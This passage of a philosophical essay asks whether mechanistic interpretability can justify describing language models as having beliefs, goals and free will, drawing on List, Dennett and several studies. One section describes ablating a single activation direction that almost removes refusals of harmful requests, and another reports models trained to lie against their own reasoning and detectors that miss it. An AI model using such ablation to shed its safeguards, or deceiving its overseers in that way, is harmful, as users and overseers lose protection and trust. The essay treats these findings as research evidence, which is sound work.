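In this simple case, a full set of tests would give reason to doubt the false rule that women take plural verbs. The rule predicts the right result for three of the four combinations of base and source, but it fails when both sentences are about a woman, because the swap then changes nothing and the model correctly writes "is". But Sutter and colleagues also found what they call parasite features in models trained on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching the algorithm under interventions is necessary for a faithful description but not sufficient.

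An interchange result thus depends partly on an assumption about how the network stores information. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should state such assumptions whenever they make causal claims, including the assumption that the network still corresponds to the high-level model during the intervention.

### Many algorithms in one network

In very small networks, researchers can count the descriptions that fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then searched for explanations in two ways.

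First, they looked for circuits that still gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. They found 85, and could interpret the units in each circuit as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways, which gives more than 45,000 explanations in total.

Méloux and colleagues started their second search from two algorithms. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. The other checks whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is. They tested every way of aligning these steps with groups of units and found 159 alignments with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

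They repeated the experiment with hidden layers of two to five units. The median number of interpreted circuits per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, up to about four gates.

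These counts overstate the disagreement in one respect. If a network has two routes to the same answer, like the overdetermined network with the duplicate unit h3, it contains two circuits that are each sufficient, and a complete description would mention both. The second search is more troubling because the algorithms differ in their intermediate steps. Only one of them includes working out whether both inputs are 1.

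It is also unclear how far the results extend to large models. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks and tasks are very simple, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

One reply is that we don't need a unique description. Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation is good enough if it lets us predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, can describe the same mechanical system using Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics. The two formulations start from different quantities but make the same predictions, so physicists can use either without deciding which is true. By this standard, "prefers B" is a good description of the example network, because it correctly predicts the output for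 every input and every swap of the difference, and lets us work out what to change if we want B.

The reply works well for claims about the output, on which the rival descriptions agree. It works less well for extending a description to untested cases. The alignment with h2 also predicts and controls the network perfectly as long as h1 is 1, but someone who relied on it would make a wrong prediction the first time h1 was 3. Geiger, Harding and Icard accordingly think that questions about which maps to allow are best settled by looking at generalisation and prediction. But if two descriptions make all the same predictions, we can't choose between them by their usefulness. If only one of them attributes a preference to the network, we need a different reason to prefer it.

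### What can finite experiments establish?

Nobody can run every possible interchange intervention on a language model. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask which claims about a mechanism a limited number of experiments can support. Their central quantity, D*, is the *information distance* between the actual mechanism and the nearest alternative that would make the claim false. It measures how much evidence each experiment provides against that alternative, on average, if we choose the best available experiments.

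If D* is zero, no number of experiments can establish the claim. If it is positive, a test that wrongly accepts the claim with a probability of at most α, and is sure to accept it eventually when it is true, needs on average at least this many experiments:

ln(1/α) / D*

The example network and its twin illustrate both cases. They have the same output probabilities on every input, so D* is zero if we can only choose inputs and read outputs. If we also set A's logit to 0.5 on the input (1, 0) and sample the output, the example network outputs B with probability 0.622 and the twin does so with probability 0.378. Each run provides 0.122 units of information on average, so ruling out the twin with an error probability of 5 per cent takes at least ln(20)/0.122, or about 25, runs on average. With greedy decoding, the same intervention would distinguish the two networks in one run.

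He and colleagues applied this to the size of circuits. In one set of experiments, they trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones. All 30 were always right, but the smallest group of units that could carry the answer from one run to another more than 90 per cent of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

They then audited seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, on tasks such as naming a country's capital and working out who received something in a sentence. For each model and task, they first searched for small sets of attention heads that carried the answer. Before testing on new prompts, they wrote down claims such as "at most three heads are enough" and predicted how many interventions each would take to establish. Of 223 claims, 220 passed, each taking between 32 and about 45,000 interventions.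 The number fell within the predicted range in 89 per cent of cases; they had designed the ranges to contain 80 per cent. The 5 per cent error limit applies to each claim separately, so a few of the 220 could in principle be wrong, but every set of heads also passed a further check on fresh prompts.

Showing that no smaller set would work is much harder. We can show that three heads are enough by finding one set of three that works, but to show that two are not enough we have to rule out every pair, and some models had more than 165,000 pairs. This took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions. The tests still gave exact answers in six of the sixteen combinations of model and task. A model with 1.5 billion parameters needed exactly two heads to recall capitals, while a smaller and a larger model from the same family needed exactly three.

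The usual practice of trying every candidate on the same batch of prompts and reporting the best score is less reliable. In models for which He and colleagues knew the true success rates, they made the claim false by setting the threshold half a percentage point above the best circuit's true success rate. The usual method still accepted the claim 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent of the time with 2,000. The number of interventions a proper test needs grows with the inverse square of the distance to the threshold, so halving that distance requires about four times as many.

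One of their audits comes close to an agential claim. Language models trained to follow instructions usually refuse harmful requests, and earlier research had traced this to a single direction in their activations. In five models, He and colleagues established with 120 to 200 interventions that removing one direction would stop refusals for more than 90 per cent of such requests. On a larger set of 572 requests, the share refused was 65 to 91 per cent before the removal and at most 1.4 per cent after it. The experiments show that refusals depend on the direction. They do not show that removing it removes the model's unwillingness to help, although that is a natural way to describe the result. The direction might instead represent the harmfulness of the request, and a model that no longer recognised harm would also stop refusing. The experiments also do not show that a model that refused could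 have helped without the intervention.

### What the word "prefers" adds

Even if an alignment with a simple map passes every test we can think of, including on unfamiliar inputs, the tests don't show that a high-level variable is a preference. The high-level model consists only of variables, their possible values and the rules that connect them. We could rename "prefers B" as "the second number is larger" or "the scales tip to the right", and every interchange intervention would have the same result.

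The variable's causal role may give us some evidence of its content. Geiger, Harding and Icard follow philosophers who hold that an internal state gets its content from this role, which includes its causes and effects. In the example network, the relative size of the inputs causes the difference d, and d determines the output. This role fits "the second number is larger" at least as well as it fits "prefers B".

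To find a role that only a preference would fit, we need a network in which beliefs and goals can vary separately. Suppose the network is told to name either the larger or the smaller of two numbers. A high-level model of it could have one variable for which number is larger and another for whether the goal is to name the larger or the smaller. The model outputs B if the second number is larger and the goal is to name the larger, or if the first is larger and the goal is to name the smaller. We could then swap either the belief or the goal between runs while leaving the other alone. If both kinds of swap changed the network's output as the model predicts, we would have evidence of two states that combine to produce an action, as beliefs and desires do in people.

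The example network would fail this test because it has no activation that could correspond to a changeable goal. We can call d a belief about the numbers and say that the goal is built into the weights, or we can call d a preference and leave out beliefs. Both descriptions fit the same map. Even if a network passed, the test would show only that it has the right pattern of dependence. Whether that pattern is enough for having a goal depends on what goals are, so the answer rests on the case for agential explanation as well as on the experiments.

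The map doesn't supply an open alternative either. "Prefers B" can be true or false, and the high-level model specifies what would follow from each value. But on (1, 0) the model's rule makes "prefers B" false, so it outputs A, and that output is as fixed as the network's. To make the variable true, we have to intervene from outside, just as we do when we set h2 to 2.

Causal abstraction is in tension with the kind of alternative List describes. The coarse state x1 = 1 leaves both outputs possible. But a deterministic high-level model with x1 as its only input would have to output both A and B when x1 is 1, so it can't be an abstraction of the network on (1, 0) and (1, 2). If we add x2 as an input, the model can be an abstraction of the network, but then only one output is possible. A probabilistic model could keep x1 as its only input, but we could not work out its probabilities from the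 network alone, because they depend on how often each input occurs.

List's branches exist only if the coarse description omits details that affect the output, which a deterministic causal abstraction must keep. So under greedy decoding, a set of agential variables can either leave two outputs possible or predict the output correctly on every input, but not both.

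## What does each description say that the other cannot?

Anyone with a network's weights, its input and enough computing power can calculate its output under greedy decoding without mentioning beliefs or goals. An agential description that leaves two outputs possible can't improve on that prediction. To be worth having, it must help us with something else, such as knowing what to change to get a different output, or which details we can ignore.

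### Explaining a system by its beliefs and goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett said that we take the *physical stance* towards a system when we explain its behaviour by its physical make-up, and the *intentional stance* when we explain it by beliefs and desires. For Dennett, a system needs nothing more to count as an intentional system than that the intentional stance yields plenty of useful predictions about it. A system is then an agent as long as explaining its behaviour by beliefs and desires works.

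List expects many people to object that this makes agency depend on the observer, and his own version is more realist. He treats the success of intentional explanations as an *indicator* of agency (evidence for it) rather than the *criterion* (what agency consists in). For example, a driving licence is evidence that its owner can drive, but the ability doesn't consist in having the licence. Similarly, the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

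List thinks a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternatives to choose from, and has causal control over its actions. He looks for explanatory reasons to attribute each of these properties. His argument about control is the most precise and applies directly to networks.

### Which cause makes the difference?

Activations are enough to produce a network's output, which seems to leave nothing for a belief or preference to cause. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made this argument about people. If a state of the brain is enough to produce an action, he argued, a mental state that supervenes on it cannot also cause the action. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, reply that being enough for an effect is not the same as causing it. A man who takes a contraceptive pill is certain not to get pregnant, but the pill is not the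 reason. They hold that a cause has to make a difference. A mental state is a *difference-making* cause of an action if two counterfactuals are true:

1. If the person did not have the mental state, she would not perform the action.
2. If she had the mental state in other similar circumstances, she would also perform the action.

Someone's intention to vote "yes" counts as the cause of her raising her arm, but the exact state of her neurons does not, because she would still have had the intention and raised her arm if one neuron had fired a moment later.

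The two conditions together exclude causes that are too specific or not specific enough. Suppose a drug cures patients at 150 mg or more, and a patient recovers after taking 150 mg. Taking *at least* 150 mg made the difference. "Exactly 150 mg" is too specific, since 200 mg would also have cured her, and "more than 50 mg" is not specific enough, since 100 mg would not have. Ties aside, the same test identifies a cause for the example network's output on (1, 0).

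| Possible cause of output A | Without it, would the output be B? | With it, would the output always be A? |
|---|---|---|
| h1 is 1 and h2 is 0 | Not always: (2, 1) also gives A | Yes |
| h1 is greater than 0 | Yes | No: (1, 2) gives B |
| h1 is greater than h2 | Yes | Yes |

The network outputs A because h1 is greater than h2, although the exact activations are enough for that output. Kim would object that by causation he means producing an effect, not just dependence between variables. List and Menzies answer that nobody has clearly explained what production is.

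But the cause that passes in the table is not a mental state, and the same problem affects the main example in List and Menzies's paper. A team led by Richard Andersen recorded neurons in a brain region that encodes monkeys' plans to reach for things. The team's program used the firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5 per cent accuracy. Many different sequences of firing give the same average rate, so the monkey's intention makes the difference and the exact sequence does not. But each intention goes with a distinctive pattern of average rates, which would presumably also pass the test. The test favours coarse causes over fine ones, whether the coarse causes are mental or physical. Kroedel (2019), in *Mental Causation by Counterfactual Dependence*, notes that the underlying principle also yields higher-level causes that are not mental.

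The second counterfactual can even count against an agential description. Suppose we say the model in our earlier example answered "Canberra" because it believed Canberra was the capital. With the other wording, it answered "Sydney". Either the model still had the belief, in which case the belief does not reliably produce the answer, or the belief depended on the wording and so hardly counts as a belief.

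List and Menzies discuss an extreme case of such fragile causation, from the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis writes a letter of recommendation that gets somebody a job. The rival candidate moves to another city, marries there and has descendants, one of whom dies. Without the letter, this descendant would never have lived or died, yet we hesitate to say that the letter caused the death, because so many small changes would have broken the connection. A belief that leads to the right answer under only one wording is a much less remote cause, but a small change in wording would likewise break its connection to the right answer.

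### Where are the controls?

John Campbell, on whom List relies here, calls a variable a *control variable* for an outcome if changing it changes the outcome systematically. He argues that the control variables for human action are psychological, and that there are none at the physical level. In *Is Psychology Ineliminable from Psychiatry, in Finding the Causal Structure of Disorders?*, he imagines a billiard table with so little friction that the balls roll for months after one shot. On several Mondays at 4.15, they all gather in the top-left corner. If the balls have iron cores and a movable magnet sits under the table, the magnet's position is a control variable for where they gather. Without a magnet, the first shot still determines everything, but changing its force or direction does not systematically change where the balls later gather. Campbell thinks it is then a mistake to ask why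 they gathered in that corner rather than another.

Suppose a group of people agree to meet every Monday at 4.15, and Martian physicists track their bodies as we might track the balls. The people would have met elsewhere if they had agreed on another place, which explains why they met here rather than there. The Martians could predict every movement and still conclude that there is no such explanation.

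In the talk, Campbell says only that there may be no physical control variable, and asks whether every higher-level cause must rest on one. Evidence from neural networks supports this caution. We can set any activation to any value, and some work very well as controls. In the models that He and colleagues studied, removing a single direction almost eliminated refusals of harmful requests. This direction is hard to assign to either of the levels List contrasts, the low-level algorithm and the higher-level representations. If it represents the harmfulness of a request, it belongs to both.

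Agential control variables still have advantages. Researchers had to know what counts as a refusal before they could look for a direction that controls it, and they cannot work out from the direction in one model which numbers to change in another. If an assistant books the cheapest flight and we would rather have the fastest, telling it so will probably change the booking whichever model the travel company uses. Unlike an account of one network's weights, an explanation that mentions the assistant's goal covers all these models.

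### Why this rather than that?

List also argues for alternatives by looking at the questions people ask. People usually want to know why one thing happened *rather than* another, for instance why a self-driving car drove through a junction rather than stopping. Intentional explanations suit such questions because they present the action as one of several options.

But a question of this form requires only that the outcome would have been different if something else had been different, not that anyone had a choice. List and Menzies themselves regard all causal claims as contrastive, including the one about the drug. We can ask why a beam broke rather than held, and answer that the object on it weighed more than 10,000 pounds. We can also ask why the example network output A rather than B, and answer that h1 was greater than h2.

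An intentional explanation adds a *reason*, meaning something that counted in favour of one action from the system's point of view. The car may have driven on because it detected a lorry close behind and calculated that braking would cause a crash. From this we can learn what information would have made it stop, and we can ask whether driving on was sensible. We might be able to predict the same behaviour from a list of activations, but we could not judge from the list whether the car had a good reason.

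### The chess computer and the thermostat

By this standard, very simple machines seem to have reasons too. A chess computer considers the legal moves and makes the one that scores best by its *objective function*, a formula that encodes its goal. List nevertheless denies it free will, because we can describe it without mentioning choice, as a set of board positions and a rule that assigns each position a unique next one. Similarly, we can say that a thermostat "believes" the room is too cold and "chooses" to turn on the heating, but we can also describe it as a mechanical device that responds to temperature. List thinks we should attribute free will only if the agential explanation is clearly better than the others.

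The thermostat and the chess computer are less alike than List's treatment suggests. The mechanical account of the thermostat is complete and short. For the chess computer, the rule would be a table with far more positions than anybody could write down. In practice, we can state the rule only by saying that the computer makes the move with the highest score, which reintroduces the comparison between options. List concedes in a footnote that one might make this objection. McCarthy credits chess programs with a limited kind of free will because they compare the results of their moves.

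A language model's weights define a function from any text to the logits of the next token. If the existence of such a deterministic rule were enough to rule out choice, no language model could ever qualify, so List must mean a non-agential explanation that people can actually use. He makes this point about complex AI systems, saying that we may treat them as we treat people if non-intentional explanations of them are practically infeasible.

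### Could research take a model's alternatives away?

This seems to make a model's freedom depend on how much we know about it. If researchers eventually explain a language model as simply as we can now explain a thermostat, then by List's standard we should stop attributing choices to it. It would be strange for the model to lose its alternatives when nothing in it had changed.

List can reply that explanatory success is an indicator of agency, not a criterion for it. If so, the new explanation removes our evidence of agency but not the agency itself. This reply works well for beliefs and desires, because List defines them without mentioning explanation. Beliefs represent what things are like, and desires represent a state to achieve or rank several such states, so we can look for both inside the system.

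The same definitions make it harder to exclude the chess computer, which represents positions and ranks them. Being able to explain its moves in another way doesn't show that it lacks these states. List might say that they are too simple to be beliefs and desires, but that argument would be about what the computer contains, and the other explanation would no longer matter.

The reply is less convincing for alternatives, where List writes that what matters is whether the system is "*best explained*" as an agent that can choose between them. This reads like a criterion for having alternatives, so a model would lose them if a mechanistic explanation became the best one. List could say that he means the best *possible* explanation, not the best one found so far. New research would then never change whether a model has alternatives, but we could not be sure that any language model, or any person,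 has them now, because a better explanation might yet turn up.

List also changed his standard as he revised the paper. In the late 2024 version, he asked whether viewing a system as an agent is "explanatorily indispensable". In the August 2025 version, he asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to view it that way. Even if a mechanistic account made the agential one dispensable, we could still have good reasons to use the agential one. But chess players also have good reasons to say that a computer moved its rook to prevent checkmate. To exclude the chess computer, List has to return to the stricter demand that the agential explanation be clearly superior.

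I would put more weight on what a mechanistic explanation reveals than on how simple it is.

 

If researchers find that a model represents several answers and their consequences, and selects an answer by comparing them, they will have confirmed the agential description. If they find instead that the model matches phrases to stock replies, the agential description was always wrong, even if it predicted the replies well. Neither finding removes alternatives that the model had before.

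### Is the agency only apparent?

Critics may accept that talk of goals is useful but still regard it as shorthand. List replies that a low-level description does not make a higher-level one false. Engineers describe a computer as running applications, although it is also a physical system with electricity flowing through its chips. This shows that an agential description of a mechanism can be true, but not that it is true of any particular mechanism.

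List uses a comparison with gravity to argue that explanatory success is evidence of agency. Critics have a better objection to this than that computers are just machines. Language models learn from text written by people with beliefs and goals, so a model that reproduced the patterns in this text without having any goals would also be easy to explain as if it had them. We know of no similar reason why explanations that mention gravity would succeed if there were no gravity. Explanatory success is therefore weaker evidence of agency in a language model than in a monkey, which did not learn its behaviour from human writing.

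Jaeger's *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) makes a more radical objection, based on biology. Living things manufacture themselves. A cell produces the proteins and membranes that allow it to keep producing them, so it has a goal, staying alive, that no one gave it. An algorithm gets its objective, data and computing environment from people, and Jaeger concludes that it only acts on their behalf. Training makes this harder to see but does not change it, because people still set the task of completing text.

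Jaeger names two further differences. An organism's physical and symbolic processes are tightly integrated, whereas engineers separate software from hardware as far as they can. Organisms also live in a "large world", where information is scarce and often misleading and problems are unclear, while algorithms only deal with problems that somebody has already defined. More computing power would not remove any of these differences, so Jaeger expects algorithms to keep imitating agency without having it.

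Better performance by algorithms can't refute this argument, since Jaeger accepts that they may outdo people at particular tasks. But the argument concerns a different kind of agency from List's. Jaeger counts bacteria as agents and says natural agency requires no cognition or intention. A bacterium swimming towards food might fail List's test for the same reason as the thermostat, while a language model might pass it.

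Where a goal comes from also doesn't settle whether a system has options in pursuing it. An employee who carries out her manager's plan still makes choices. Jaeger could answer that the employee has purposes of her own and can refuse, whereas an algorithm has no purposes of its own to weigh against its instructions. That would be a good reason to deny that a model acts for itself, but it would not show that the model never compares two ways of carrying out a task.

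### Do language models have beliefs?

Jaeger thinks that the correlations a model finds in its data have no real meaning beyond the data. List quotes the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who think that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. Even a system trained only to predict tokens might form beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world would help it predict, much as people need accurate beliefs to win a board game or travel from Prague to Toronto. List also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual neurons in language models that encode places and times. This shows that the models contain such information, but a belief must also guide what a system does.

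Measuring what a model believes is still difficult. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) evaluated four lie detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what their written reasoning shows they believe. One detector read this reasoning, one used output probabilities and two used activations. In a separate test with 31 open models induced to lie by prompts, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, the three detectors that did not read the reasoning did much worse. The one that did read it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where guessing would give 0.5, but partly because Cooney had used the reasoning to verify the models' beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what models believe. If Levinstein and Herrmann are right that the question is empirical, we do not yet have a reliable way to answer it.

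The philosopher and psychologist Frank Martela nevertheless thinks that some current systems already have "functional free will". According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he applied List's three conditions to Voyager, an agent that uses a language model to play the video game Minecraft, and to Spitenik, a fictional killer drone. He found that both met the conditions, and says we need to assume such agents have free will if we want to understand and predict them. List broadly agrees with the approach but objects to the word "functional" because it suggests a lesser version of some physical kind of free will. He thinks free will exists only at the agential level.

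Martela claims that we *need* this assumption, but supporting that claim requires a comparison with rival explanations, which a fictional drone cannot provide. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) is more cautious about a similar case, in which characters in a closed simulated world make plans based on their motivations and past experiences. The paper accepts that there is a case for calling them genuine agents within the simulation. But the characters sometimes retrieve the wrong memory or invent events, and to explain what they do then, we need to know how the system stores and retrieves memories as well as what their motivations and experiences are.

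### What we can learn only from the mechanism

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a mistake by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this problem. A method that highlights the important parts of an image would have picked out the label, but would not have explained why CLIP relied on it. Researchers explained the mistake by finding neurons inside the model that respond to both images and written text.

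An agential description would not have helped us foresee the mistake. Saying that CLIP recognises apples would have led us to expect the right answer, and saying afterwards that it believed the apple was a phone only restates the error. Kästner and Crook point out that a scanner with a similar weakness could be dangerous at an airport. Nobody can test every image, so some failures will surprise us unless we know how the model works.

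The example network with the hidden pathway, which adds q = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 3) to B's logit, has the same kind of weakness. Its output correctly indicates the larger number on (1, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1). Someone who described it as trying to indicate the larger number would expect it to output A on (3, 2). But q is 2 on that input, so the logits are 6 and 7, and the network outputs B. We can predict this from the weights without having run the network on such an input.

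Some differences in output can't be explained in terms of reasons. In the Feynman experiment, for instance, rounding alone led the model to write "New York City" in some runs and "Queens" in others. Someone giving an agential description can treat this as noise, but they would need to know the mechanism to say where the noise comes from and how to remove it.

### Questions that neither description settles

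Even if we had a complete mechanistic account of a model and a very successful agential one, we would not know whether the model could deserve blame. Martela thinks free will brings AI one step closer to moral responsibility, which may eventually move from developers to the systems themselves. Whether it does depends on what responsibility requires. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a view on which free action depends on mechanisms that recognise reasons and change behaviour in response. A deterministic system could have such mechanisms. Opponents of this view typically also require that the agent could have acted otherwise with every physical fact held fixed.

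We could use both descriptions to find out whether a model responds to reasons. We could use the mechanistic one to show that, with its microstate fixed, the model could not have acted otherwise. But we cannot determine by experimenting on the model which of these matters for blame, because that is an ethical question.

The same is true of consciousness. Under List's definition, a system could have free will without experiencing anything, and he thinks a system could also have experiences without choosing anything. If blame makes sense only for beings that can feel guilt, we would need to know whether the model feels anything before blaming it. Neither its activations nor the success of agential explanations would settle that by itself.

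Responsibility may also lie with somebody else. If an airport scanner misses a weapon because of a paper label, an engineer can explain how the label caused the error. But we have to know what the manufacturer owed the passengers to decide whether it should have found the weakness before selling the scanner.
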